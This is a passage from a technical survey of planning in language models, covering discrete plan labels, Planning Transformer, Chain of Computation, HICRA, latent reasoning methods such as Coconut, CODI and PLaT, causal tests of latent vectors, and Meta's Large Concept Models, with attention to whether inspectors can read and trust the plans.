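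Joint training could also change what the labels mean. The clusters define each label at the start, but once the planner is trained on errors in predicting words, its probabilities can shift in any way that reduces those errors, whether or not they still match the clusters. Continuing to train the planner on label prediction should limit this drift, and it raised perplexity very little, so a designer who cares about readability should probably include it. Planners that were never trained on the labels did worse, with a perplexity of 25.80 at best on GPT-2, so the labels also help prediction.

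How much the language model relies on the plan depends on how it was trained. When Cornille and colleagues gave it each sentence's true label during training, its sentences later matched the plan more often. But it also relied too much on wrong predictions, and perplexity on GPT-2 rose to 26.94, worse than with no plan. As they replaced more of the true labels with the planner's imperfect predictions, perplexity improved but the text followed the plan less. They did not find a schedule that gave both good prediction and strong reliance on the plan. An unreliable planner may therefore have little influence on the text, even if its labels are easy to read.

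Discrete labels are useful to an inspector, who can list all 1,024, count how often each occurs, and swap one for another to see what changes. The inspector can also read sentences from a label's cluster to learn what it stands for. But a choice among 1,024 labels carries at most 10 bits. At a perplexity of 25, each token carries about 4.6 bits, so a 20-token sentence carries more than 90. Much of what the label leaves out is only wording, but it also leaves out the names, figures and claims that an inspector would most want to know. The planner also looks only one sentence ahead, so even a perfectly readable label reveals little about where an article is going.

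### Plans drawn as paths

In some tasks, people already know how to read the plan. *Planning Transformer* (Clinton and Lieck, 2024) deals with offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. It builds on the Decision Transformer, which treats a recording as a sequence of states, actions and future rewards, and learns to predict the next action. Small errors add up over a long run, so the new model first predicts a handful of states that it would reach later.

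Training takes these planning tokens from later points in the same recording and places them before the first action. One model learns to produce both the plan and the actions, with a combined loss of

L = α · L_action + β · L_plan

where α and β are usually both 0.5. When the agent runs, it writes a plan, acts on it, and writes a new one every 10 to 50 steps. These tokens hold continuous values, so they can carry far more than a discrete label. They are still readable because each value has a known meaning, such as a position in a maze.

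The main tests simulated a four-legged robot, the "ant", crossing a maze. In the large maze the model scored 82.3, compared with 0.0 for the Decision Transformer and 81.2 for HIQL, a strong method of a different type. In the largest maze it scored 34.9, below HIQL's 52.9. Some of the improvement over the Decision Transformer came from changes other than the plans, such as giving the model its goal as an input. In the medium maze, the model scored 41 without plans and 85.4 with them. Plans helped in every environment where Clinton and Lieck made this comparison, but only slightly in tasks with short horizons.

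The paper also shows the plans drawn on a map of the maze for one successful run and one failed run. In the successful run, the ant's path closely followed the plan. In the failed run, the plan went straight through a wall, and the ant got stuck. Someone looking at the map could have spotted the error before the ant moved. These two runs are only an illustration. The model scores lower without plans, which shows that it depends on having one, but editing a plan to send the ant somewhere else would be a stronger test of whether the plan directs the ant's path.

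Clinton and Lieck suggest that a second model could read the plans and stop the agent before it carries out an unsafe one, but they didn't build or test this safeguard. Relying on it would require knowing how often the agent follows its plan. In the failed run, the safeguard would have checked a route that the ant could not take.

### Instructions that are all the model can read

A loop can enforce something close to a strict split between planning and execution. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) use a method they call Chain of Computation, which runs a small transformer repeatedly on an external memory of numbered blocks, each holding one instruction. At each turn, the model receives a single block. It outputs the actions to take now, a pointer to the block to read next, and any new instructions, which are stored in new blocks. The process stops when the pointer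 is −1.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how this works. A player has to move a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks from peg s to peg d with a as the spare, the standard solution is

Hanoi(n, s, d, a) = Hanoi(n−1, s, a, d), then Move(n, s, d), then Hanoi(n−1, a, d, s)

The model breaks the instruction on the left into the three on the right. In later turns, it breaks these down further until only single moves remain. Anyone who knows the notation can follow every stage.

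| Task | Sizes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld (rearranging stacked blocks), one starting stack | 5–40 blocks | 100% |
| BlocksWorld, several starting stacks | 5–40 blocks | 99.89% |
| Pancake puzzle (sorting a stack by flipping its top part) | 5–40 pancakes | 100% |
| Tower of Hanoi with pointers | 1–15 disks | 92% |
| Tower of Hanoi with a stack instead of pointers | 1–20 disks | 100% |
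| Depth-first search in mazes | 11×11 to 31×31 cells | 99.3–100% |

The 92% success rate on Hanoi comes from models trained without 5% of the instructions. When Futuhi and Sturtevant withheld half, success fell to 41%. Most failures were arithmetic mistakes in updating the pointer, especially with unfamiliar numbers, so the models mainly struggled to keep track of the instructions. The stack version avoids these mistakes because the model always takes the top instruction and needs no pointer.

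The model can get information about the original problem only through the current block. It also always picks its most likely output, so the same block always produces the same result. This design guarantees that the model causally uses the instruction. But in BlocksWorld and the pancake puzzle, each block contains the complete current arrangement and the goal, so it is closer to a restatement of the whole problem at every step than to a short plan. Hanoi instructions can be brief only because the solution never needs to refer to the arrangement of the disks.

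The researchers also supplied the planning method. They generated training examples for each puzzle from a known procedure, so the model learned to follow a procedure rather than devise one. The test puzzles were new, but their sizes had appeared in training. Qwen3.5-9B, a general model about 778 times larger, completed none of the maze searches, but it was only prompted, while the small model had been trained on the task. The results show that a transformer can carry out readable instructions very reliably, but most requests to a language model come with no such procedure to follow.

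### Planning sentences in ordinary reasoning

Reasoning models already write something like a plan without any special design. The chain of thought they produce before answering mixes sentences such as "I'll solve this by applying the area formula" with calculations. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured which kinds of sentence matter most. They took ten math problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they analyzed one correct and one incorrect chain of thought, which averaged 144 sentences. GPT-4o labeled each sentence by its function, classifying about 33% as calculations and 16% as plans.

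Two ways of measuring a sentence's importance gave opposite results. In the first, the researchers stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately. Calculation sentences changed the answers most. But a calculation may appear only because an earlier sentence led the model to do it, and this method doesn't count that sentence's influence.

In the second, they removed a sentence and let the model continue from that point 100 times. They kept only the runs in which the replacement had a clearly different meaning, then compared the final answers with those from runs that kept the original sentence S:

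importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept) ]

Planning sentences and expressions of doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier," influenced the answer more than calculations or recalled facts did. Influence was measured by KL divergence (D_KL), which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Its initial approach led to 20, because each of the five hexadecimal digits usually takes four binary digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 takes only three. In sentence 13, the model planned to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that reached the right answer rose sharply. The first method misses this change because the model has not yet done the conversion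 at that point.

The researchers also checked whether sentences lead to particular later ones. In a problem about page numbers, the plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of a later sentence, "Starting with the 4's," by 0.39. This is close to the test still missing for planning tokens, because it shows that a plan's content affects what the model does next. But it is a single example, and showing how often plans work this way would require a more systematic comparison.

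A calculation can get a low score even if the model needs it. When the researchers resampled from a calculation, the model often wrote much the same calculation again, because the earlier text had already determined it. The measure therefore identifies points where the model could have continued differently. The researchers also chose problems that the model solved only some of the time, where such choices are more likely to matter.

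Attention patterns give some further support. Bogdan and colleagues identify "receiver heads", which focus on a few earlier sentences, especially plans, doubts and checks. Ablating 512 of the model's 1,920 heads, chosen for this behavior, reduced accuracy from 64% to 28%, while ablating the same number of control heads from the same layers reduced it to 37%. With 256 heads, the gap was only four points, well within the margin of error. These heads therefore matter somewhat more than others, but they are far from a dedicated planning system.

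Planning sentences in a chain of thought are thus readable, and at least on these problems, the model's later output often depends on them. They don't prevent leakage, because the model can attend to the whole prompt at every token and can compute conclusions without writing them down. A planning sentence may influence everything that follows even if the text never includes the model's reason for choosing it.

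### Extra credit for planning phrases

If planning sentences have the most influence, training could concentrate on them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, tried this by changing GRPO, a common way to train reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of answers to one problem and scores each of them. Every token in an answer then gets the same credit:

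A = reward of this answer − average reward of the group

Their method, HICRA, leaves the credit for most tokens alone but changes it for planning tokens to

A′ = A + 0.2 · |A|

Suppose one answer in a group of four is correct and earns a reward of 1. Each of its tokens gets a credit of 0.75, and each token in the wrong answers gets −0.25. For planning tokens, HICRA raises the credit to 0.90 in the correct answer and reduces the penalty to −0.20 in the wrong ones.

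To find planning tokens automatically, the researchers collected phrases of three to five words from correct solutions and grouped those with similar meanings. They kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions, on the theory that strategic language recurs across problems while calculation details don't. A typical phrase from these groups is "let's try a different approach". They counted every token outside these phrases as execution.

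HICRA beat GRPO in 27 of 30 comparisons across five text models and six math tests. For the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 68.5% to 73.1% on the 2024 AIME competition and from 60.0% to 65.1% on the 2025 one. Llama-3.1-8B gained at most 2.1 points on four tests and lost ground on the other two. For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers also list results for another training method, ORZ, which matched HICRA on four of the six tests and beat it on another. Concentrating training on planning phrases seems to help, but other changes to training can help about as much.

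Haozhe Wang and colleagues motivate the method with a pattern they saw during ordinary training. Models first became more confident in their calculations. Their planning phrases then became more varied while accuracy and answer length continued to rise. In stronger models, the first phase was short or absent. The researchers conclude that better planning causes the later gains. The pattern fits that explanation but can't establish it, because longer answers also contain more checking and calculation.

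The phrases also reveal little about the plan. "Let's try a different approach" marks a change of plan, but the new plan is in the words that follow, which HICRA mostly counts as execution. An inspector could use such phrases to find decisions, but not to learn what the model had decided.

The formula may also weaken the link between these phrases and actual planning, because a model could learn to write more of them without planning any better. In the example above, a phrase that appears once in each of the four answers gets a total credit of zero under GRPO, since it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Under HICRA its total is 0.90 − 3 × 0.20 = 0.30, so training encourages the phrase anyway. Resampling the phrases after training, as Bogdan and colleagues did with whole sentences, would show whether they still influence the answer.

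## A latent planner with a separate text decoder

Planning tokens leave the reasoning itself in text, which is slow because the model needs a full pass through its layers for every token. Text also commits the model to a solution early, because after writing the first step, it can't keep another solution open without writing that out too. Some researchers have therefore moved the reasoning into vectors, which people can't read. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced PLaT (Planning with Latent Thoughts), which also reasons in vectors but adds a separate decoder that can turn them into text.

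### Reasoning in vectors

Coconut feeds a language model's last-layer vector back in as the next input, instead of turning it into a token as an ordinary model would. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, argued that such a vector can hold several possible next steps at once. The model could then explore many paths in parallel, as in a breadth-first search, rather than following only one.

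Coconut's training starts with a model that writes out its reasoning. At each stage, a vector replaces one more written step, until none remain. The finished model produces a fixed number of vectors, often six, then writes its answer.

*CODI* (2025) describes a model that runs in a similar loop but learns differently. One model practices two tasks, a "teacher" task of writing out the reasoning and a "student" task of producing vectors instead. The total loss is

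L = α · L_teacher + β · L_student + γ · L_KD

The first two terms penalize errors in the text each task produces. The third penalizes differences between the teacher's and the student's internal states at the token just before the answer.

Neither method trains a way to read the individual vectors. Both use the loose form of the split, in which the model can still attend to the whole question when it writes the answer, so it could ignore the vectors.

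The vectors are nevertheless fairly easy to read on simple arithmetic. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), Dilgren and Wiegreffe multiplied each vector by the unembedding matrix and took the ten highest-scoring tokens. For 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model, these tokens and the numbers in the question contained every step of a valid solution. Solutions to other problems appeared in only 2% to 8%. They also changed a number in the question to see whether the value in the vector changed to match. For Coconut built on GPT-2, the values for every step changed correctly in at least one of three attempts for 93% of correct answers, and in all three attempts for 67%. To be useful here, a trained decoder therefore has to offer more than a list of likely tokens.

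### How PLaT works

PLaT's planner and decoder have separate weights and train together. The planner reads the question x and produces a series of vectors:

s₁ = φ(M(x))

s_k = φ(M(x, s₁, …, s_{k−1}))

M is a transformer, and φ is a small network that converts M's last-layer vector at the final position into a form M can take as input. Each new vector depends on the question and all earlier vectors. The planner always produces the same series of vectors for a given question.

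To prepare the training data, the researchers cut each written solution into segments of at most K tokens. Every segment y_k has its own group of L vectors, S_k. The main setting is K = 8 and L = 1, or one vector for every eight tokens. The cuts don't depend on the content, so a segment may end in the middle of an equation.

The decoder receives the current group and writes the segment one token at a time. It sees neither the question nor any earlier segment. The probability of a complete solution is therefore

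p(y | x) = Π_k p(y_k | S_k(x))

This is the strict form of the split, applied to one segment at a time. There is no sum over plans because each question has only one. Both parts learn from a single reconstruction loss:

L_rec = − Σ_k Σ_j log P(y_{k,j} | S_k, y_{k,<j})

Here y_{k,j} is the j-th token of segment k, and y_{k,<j} are the tokens before it in the same segment. The loss is low when the decoder can reproduce the training solution from the vectors alone.

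When the system runs, the decoder turns each group into text, and a program checks the accumulated text for the phrase "The answer is:". Once that phrase appears, the system stops at the next end-of-text token, or at a preset limit if none comes. Harder problems can therefore get more vectors than easy ones, whereas Coconut and CODI use a fixed number. The decoded text affects when the planner stops but is never fed back into it.

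The planner therefore has to do much of what would normally be execution. In one GSM8K problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, and 30 + 40 = 70. The planner can't read the 30 from the decoded text when it needs to add it, so it must have computed that value itself.

Each vector is also large enough to encode the exact wording. It has 768 continuous values, and specifying eight tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 takes at most 125 bits. A plan should leave some of the wording open, but the loss rewards a vector that determines all eight tokens. PLaT separates reasoning from putting it into words, as its designers intended, but this is different from separating planning from execution.

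### Many answers from one plan

Jiecong Wang and colleagues compared PLaT with written reasoning, Coconut and CODI, all built on the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They drew 128 answers to each question and measured Pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of the first k answers was correct. They trained the GSM8K models on short solutions written as equations. For MATH-500, a set of competition problems, they trained separate models on longer solutions and used 16 tokens per segment for PLaT. The table gives percentages.

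| Method | GSM8K, Pass@1 | GSM8K, Pass@128 | MATH-500, Pass@1 | MATH-500, Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 49.96 | 93.18 | 16.20 | 77.70 |
| Coconut | 27.52 | 58.07 | 5.20 | 27.60 |
| CODI | 54.55 | 72.37 | 7.70 | 38.70 |
| PLaT | 36.20 | 80.59 | 2.50 | 44.80 |

On GSM8K, PLaT's first answer is correct much less often than CODI's, but its 128 samples include a correct answer more often than CODI's do. Written reasoning beats PLaT on both measures across all four grade-school datasets and all three model sizes in the study. On MATH-500, PLaT's first answer is almost always wrong.

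The researchers present PLaT as a source of candidate answers for another system to choose from. That is a reasonable use, but the same numbers weaken the claim that the vectors are plans, because the vectors often don't determine the answer. All 128 answers to a question come from the same vectors, and only the decoder samples at random. In one example, the decoder's most likely answer was −10, but a random sample from the same state gave the correct answer, 10.

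Coverage can be high even when the plan doesn't make the right answer the most likely one. If the decoder gives the correct answer a probability of 2%, at least one of 128 samples will contain it about 92% of the time. Samples also vary widely with written reasoning, but each answer follows from the steps in its text. CODI's smaller gap between Pass@1 and Pass@128 suggests that its internal state determines the answer more firmly, although nobody trained a decoder to read that state.

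PLaT's low single-answer accuracy might instead come from its decoder, which works with very little context. The researchers tested this by giving the decoder more context.

| What the decoder sees | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Current vector only | 36.20 | 80.59 |
| Current and earlier vectors | 38.51 | 78.85 |
| Question, current and earlier vectors | 31.61 | 80.29 |

Adding the question made single answers worse, so the missing context is probably not the main problem. This is encouraging for strict splits. But each row comes from one trained model, and the repeated runs only resampled from it, so differences of a few points could be due to chance in training.

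Segment length mattered more. Pass@1 fell to 13.98% with two tokens per vector and was 32.79% with 32. Using one vector for each solution step gave 37.86% at Pass@1 and 80.82% at Pass@128, about the same as the main setting. These vectors would be easier to inspect because each would cover a whole equation, but training them requires solutions with clearly marked steps.

PLaT saves a modest amount of time. On 200 GSM8K questions with GPT-2, it took 237.5 milliseconds per question, compared with 349.6 for written reasoning, 240.0 for CODI and 100.6 for Coconut. It is faster than written reasoning because it skips most of the intermediate text, so decoding every vector for inspection would lose some of the savings.

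### A side view of the computation

In written reasoning, each sentence is an input to everything that follows, which is why removing one could change the answer in Bogdan and colleagues' experiments. PLaT's planner doesn't read the intermediate text that the decoder produces, so replacing "10 × 3 = 30" with nonsense in that text would not affect the planner's later steps.

The formula for p(y | x) also implies that, once the question is fixed, the decoder samples each segment independently of the others. One sample for the Carmen problem might contain "10 × 3 = 30" and another "10 × 3 = 20", but both would have the same chance of ending in 70. A mistake in one sample's decoded steps therefore doesn't make its answer less likely to be right than another sample's. It may still indicate that the planner handles the question poorly, in which case all the samples are less reliable.

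PLaT's readout has one advantage over an ordinary probe, because the decoder that writes the intermediate steps also writes the answer. Information about the question can reach the answer only through the planner's vectors, so the model must use the vectors that produce the answer. It is less clear that the model uses the earlier vectors. The planner has access to the question at every step, so it could compute the answer directly from the question even if the earlier vectors decode into accurate intermediate steps. The loss rewards accurate decoding of those vectors whether or not later steps depend on them.

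A single readout also gives an incomplete picture of a vector. The researchers sampled ten readouts at each position for all 1,319 GSM8K test questions and found an average of 4.65 different segments per position, of which a language model judged 4.35 to be compatible with a correct solution. At the end of the reasoning, PLaT still averaged 3.50 different readouts, compared with 1.93 for written reasoning.

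These counts probably overstate how many different ideas a vector holds. Any difference in the text counts as a new readout, so "3 × 10" and "10 × 3" count as two. The judge was also lenient, rejecting a fragment only if it was nonsense or contained a complete equation that was wrong. A human reviewer agreed with the judge on 92% of 200 fragments but could see its verdicts while deciding. The judge had accepted five of the 19 fragments that the reviewer considered invalid. The researchers say the variety does not show that the readouts belong to distinct solution strategies.

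They write that the readout's usefulness for auditing "remains unverified", since fluent text can be wrong or misdescribe the computation behind an answer. They propose future tests of how changing the vectors affects the readouts and answers.

### Editing a vector to match a different plan

Such a test could use the Carmen problem. A researcher would run the planner on a version with 4 crosswords, take the vector that decodes to "10 × 4 = 40", and insert it in place of the one that decodes to "10 × 3 = 30" in the original run, where the question still mentions 3 crosswords. If the planner uses what the readout describes, a later vector should decode to "40 + 40 = 80" and the answer should change to 80. If the answer stays at 70, the planner doesn't depend on that vector, or can recover from the change. If the answer becomes some other number, the vector affects the answer, but the readout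 doesn't explain how.

The PLaT variant with one vector per solution step would suit this test best, because the edit would replace exactly one equation. Inserting a different vector with the same readout would be a useful addition to a random control, and should leave the answer at 70.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) applies this kind of standard to written reasoning. Each intervention has a known target answer, and the test is whether the model switches to it. Most tests of latent reasoning measure only whether the answer changes or gets worse, and any sufficiently disruptive edit can cause that.

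### Causal tests of Coconut and CODI

The simplest of several related experiments on Coconut and CODI removes some or all of the vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the latent reasoning short and found that, on two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no vectors. They then trained models that could answer directly, with written reasoning or with vectors, so that all three modes learned from the same data. On the logic puzzles, scores with vectors were always within 0.4 percentage points of scores when answering directly. Hao and colleagues had used these puzzles to argue that the vectors carry out a parallel search, so this is strong evidence against that explanation of Coconut's good scores. On GSM8K, however, the models did need at least some of their vectors.

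Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one vector at a time to zero. This changed 10% to 20% or more of GSM8K answers in several models, but mostly fewer than 10% of answers to commonsense questions. They also measured how changing one step affected later ones. In written reasoning, each step mainly influenced the next, but in the latent models the influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went from an early vector directly to the last. So someone who reads the vectors in order, assuming each follows from the one before, may misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

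Transplanting vectors from one question to another is closer to the Carmen test. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) did this with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Swapping the written reasoning between questions reduced accuracy from 63–75% to 24–43%. Swapping Coconut's vectors changed accuracy by at most 3.4 points. But the models had learned to reason in vectors on logic puzzles, so they may never have learned to use the vectors for exam questions.

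Chang, Bai and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), but their figures don't support it well. Transplanting the whole series of vectors from one problem to another changed only 2.5% of answers, compared with 95.0% for transplanting written reasoning. The vectors therefore transferred very little, and there may not have been much to transfer, since removing them all changed only 10.7% of answers. The researchers nevertheless describe the result as successful "plan transfer", because the vectors did better than written reasoning on a measure of whether the model moved toward the donor problem's answer (48.3% against 30.0%).

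Chang and colleagues had more success with small edits to a single early vector. Nudging it in the direction that made the correct answer more likely changed 24.1% of answers, which shows that the vector can steer the answer. But they calculated the edit from the answer they wanted, not from anything a person could read in the vector, so the result doesn't show that the model uses that readable content.

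The clearest evidence that a readable intermediate value affects the answer comes from a much simpler task. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), Liang and Pan trained a three-layer CODI model to compute

s₂ = x₁ · x₂ + 1, then s₃ = s₂ · x₃ + 1

where both results are remainders after division by 50. The intermediate value s₂ was readable at all six latent positions. The researchers changed x₂, which made the answer wrong, and then restored the original internal state at one position at a time. Restoring it at the marker that opens the latent reasoning brought back the correct answer in every case at the best layer. The first latent position recovered about 80% of answers and the second about 70%, but the later ones recovered none.

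If restoring s₂ at a single position has no effect, that doesn't prove the model ignores that position, because the other positions still held the wrong value. Even so, s₂ was just as readable where restoring it had no effect as where it did. Similarly, PLaT's readouts could be accurate at every step even if only a few steps influence the answer.

The last input, x₃, also leaked straight from the question to the answer, so restoring the latent positions after a change to x₃ never helped. With four or more calculations in a row, usually only the last one or two intermediate values were readable.

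A model's reliance on its vectors can also change during training. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) followed Coconut and CODI through training. They altered logic puzzles so that the other option became correct, and counted how often a model that had solved the original puzzle switched its answer too. Over two stages of Coconut's training on GPT-2, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the share of correct switches fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. The model's answers had come to depend less on the facts that determined the correct option. Replacing all its vectors with noise also had less and less effect.

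In the same study, when Coconut was trained on grade-school math, it came to rely less on its vectors if it had to choose between two answers, but more if it had to produce the number itself. Having only two options may make shortcuts easier to find.

Jin and colleagues also moved vectors between the original and altered versions of a logic puzzle, which applies the Carmen test to the whole series at once. The answer rarely changed, but Coconut hardly depends on its vectors for this task, so the result is little evidence about arithmetic. On the open-ended math problems, where the vectors do matter, they measured how often answers changed but not whether they changed to the answer that the new vectors implied.

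They also found that training Coconut's vectors directly on the steps they replaced made the model respond better to altered puzzles later in training, which is promising for PLaT. PLaT trains all its vectors on the text of the solution, and its decoder can't use the question to bypass them. PLaT also writes out its answers instead of choosing between two. Its vectors may therefore have more influence than Coconut's, and the Carmen test would show whether that influence matches the text an inspector reads.

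## Language models that predict whole sentences or chunks

PLaT's experiments covered only math problems. Meta had already tried a similar division on general text, at a larger scale, with a model that predicts a vector for the next sentence and a separate decoder that turns the vector into words. *Large Concept Models* presented this design in December 2024 as a proof of concept. In it, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues argue that people usually settle on a sequence of ideas before choosing words. For example, a researcher who gives the same talk several times will word it differently each time. Later models still predict units larger than a token, but they learn to do so differently.

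### One vector per sentence

A program first cuts the text into sentences and splits any longer than about 200 characters. An encoder called SONAR turns each sentence into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The Large Concept Model (LCM), a transformer, reads the vectors of all the sentences so far and predicts the vector of the next sentence. SONAR's decoder then turns that vector into text. The researchers kept the encoder and decoder fixed while training the LCM.

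SONAR comes from machine translation. Its encoder learned to compress a sentence into a single vector, and its decoder learned to use that vector to write the sentence in another language, or to restore the original when the encoder had received a corrupted copy. The decoder attends only to the vector (*SONAR*, 2023). Within each sentence, this is the strict form of the split between planning and execution, so the vector has to encode every name and number.

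The vector doesn't determine the output language, since SONAR can decode it into any of 200 languages. Barrault and colleagues trained their largest LCM on English alone and tested how well it summarized news in other languages. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written reference. Across six languages that Llama 3.1 8B officially supports, including English, the LCM averaged 20.2 and Llama 19.7. *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* found that an LCM trained on English text could also interpret images and videos once another encoder had mapped them into SONAR's space. The LCM's predictions therefore seem largely independent of language.

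A SONAR vector is closer to a compressed copy of a sentence than to an outline of it, because it leaves much less of the wording open. With a fine-tuned decoder, SONAR restored sentences from web text closely enough to score 87.5 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap.

### Too many possible next sentences

The simplest version of the LCM learns by regression. It outputs a single vector, and training reduces the squared distance to the true one:

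loss = ‖x̂_n − x_n‖²

Training a model to predict the next sentence's vector by minimizing squared error works badly when several very different sentences could come next. Suppose two are equally likely, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Predicting either one gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 1. Predicting the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), always gives a squared error of 0.5. Training therefore favors the midpoint, which may not correspond to any sensible sentence.

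The measurements fit this explanation. On web text, the regression model's vectors were closer to the true ones than a diffusion model's were, at a distance of 0.204 compared with 0.265. But when the researchers decoded both models' vectors into sentences and encoded those sentences again, both distances were 0.261. The regression model's sentences also had almost no connection to the preceding text, as measured by how much that text helped GPT-2 predict them.

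Diffusion models, which are common in image generation, avoid averaging by starting from random noise. During training, the researchers mix a true vector x with noise ε:

noisy vector = α·x + σ·ε, where α² + σ² = 1

The model learns to recover x from the noisy vector and the earlier sentences. To write a new sentence, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up over 40 steps. Different starting noise can lead to different sentences, so the model can produce one possible sentence instead of a blend of several.

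The researchers also tried replacing each vector with a sum of 64 entries, one from each of 64 learned lists of 8,192 entries. Recording which entries were chosen takes 832 bits, about nine times what a good language model needs to encode a 20-token sentence. Even so, the unmodified decoder restored sentences from these sums only about 70% as well as from the original vectors. Discrete codes for whole sentences may therefore be too long to serve as readable labels, at least in a space like SONAR's, which was not designed for this purpose.

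### Scores against token-level models

Barrault and colleagues first compared sentence-level versions with about 1.6 billion parameters on story writing. The regression model scored 23.7 on ROUGE-L, the discrete versions 28.0 and 30.9, and the two diffusion versions 33.4 and 33.6. In the paper's fairest comparison, a token-level Llama with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on the same data, scored 34.9, slightly higher than the diffusion versions, and also wrote the most coherent stories.

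The team then trained a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters on about 2.7 trillion tokens, or 142 billion sentences, and compared it with public models of similar size. The table shows results for summaries of news articles. Classifiers scored the summaries from 0 to 1 for fluency and for coverage, which is how well a summary captures the article's main ideas.

| Summary written by | CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L | CNN/DailyMail, fluency | XSum, ROUGE-L | XSum, fluency | XSum, coverage |
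|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCM 7B | 36.5 | 0.77 | 23.7 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.1 | 0.97 | 21.2 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.0 | 0.97 | 20.4 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 7B | 31.1 | 0.96 | 18.2 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| People (the references) | – | 0.85 | – | 0.99 | 0.42 |

The LCM had the highest word overlap of these models but the lowest fluency and, on XSum, the lowest coverage. The researchers suggest that the classifiers may favor text written by ordinary language models, since human summaries also score lower on some measures. That could explain part of the gap on CNN/DailyMail, but not the fluency gap on XSum, where the human summaries scored higher than every model.

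When summarizing documents of about 5,000 words to a tenth of their length, the LCM scored 29.4 on ROUGE-L, about the same as Gemma and better than Mistral, but far below Llama's 42.9. The LCM's training data contained few long documents, and the researchers say Llama's may have included the test material. When the task was to expand a short CNN/DailyMail summary into a full article, the LCM's fluency score fell to 0.47, while the other models scored between 0.84 and 0.96.

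All of these tasks involve open-ended writing. The forum post *Distillation of Meta’s Large Concept Models Paper* calls the lack of standard tests such as MMLU disappointing. Without them, the results can't show whether a model that predicts whole sentences can answer factual questions or solve problems as well as one that predicts tokens.

### Fragile vectors

A predicted vector is never exactly right, so the design depends on small errors having small effects. Barrault and colleagues tested this by adding noise at nine strengths to the vectors of 50 million pieces of text and comparing the decoded text with the original. They call a vector fragile if it easily loses its meaning. Longer sentences were more fragile, and the most fragile 5% were typically links, references, ID codes, numbers and text that mixed languages. Training the decoder on noisy vectors made it more robust. But it still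 can't look back at the prompt to correct a name or number, and the researchers warn that the factual accuracy of fragile sentences "may easily be compromised".

"Large Concept Models" traces other problems to the choice of sentences as the unit. Almost every sentence in a large collection of text is unique, so the model rarely sees the same target twice. A token-level model can also assign a probability to each token in its vocabulary, but the LCM has no list of possible sentences to rank. The paper's diffusion model can't easily score alternative sentences either, which rules out searching for the best sequence. SONAR causes further problems because it learned from fairly short sentences, and its training only ensured that sentences with very similar meanings would be close together.

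### Training through the decoder

Some of these problems come from measuring error in the vector space. *SONAR-LLM* (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sentence vectors but goes back to scoring tokens. The model predicts one vector for the next sentence. The fixed SONAR decoder then assigns a probability to each token of the true sentence, and the model is trained to raise those probabilities, much as in PLaT. It needs one step per sentence instead of 40.

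The team trained four kinds of model on simple children's stories and had GPT-4o grade the continuations out of 10. These are the results at the largest size, which has about 900 million parameters in the token-level version.

| Model | Grammar | Coherence | Plot | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level model | 9.1 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| LCM, diffusion | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
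| LCM, regression | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

Scoring the words clearly helped, but the token-level model was still well ahead, even on plot and coherence, where a model that predicts whole sentences should have an advantage. SONAR-LLM had fewer trainable parameters (about 700 million), which may explain a little of the gap. Larger versions, with 1.3 billion parameters, came fairly close to the token-level model on XSum summaries (18.5 against 20.2 on ROUGE-L) but did worse on CNN/DailyMail, where copying exact phrases raises the score.

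Dragunov and colleagues also tested whether the model could find a number in a long text and repeat it exactly. It succeeded 21.6% of the time with the decoder fixed and 41% when they trained the decoder too, so much of the difficulty was in turning the predicted vector back into digits. Training the decoder made no significant difference to the quality of summaries. A vector can apparently preserve the gist of a sentence well enough for ordinary prose while losing the details that a prompt asks for.

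The main practical benefit is that long texts need less computation, because attention compares far fewer items. Dragunov and colleagues calculate that SONAR-LLM needs less computation than a token-level model from about 4,096 tokens upward. However, they assumed sentences of 60 tokens, while sentences in the LCM's training data averaged about 19. Shorter sentences would reduce the benefit.

### A coarser unit and a plan

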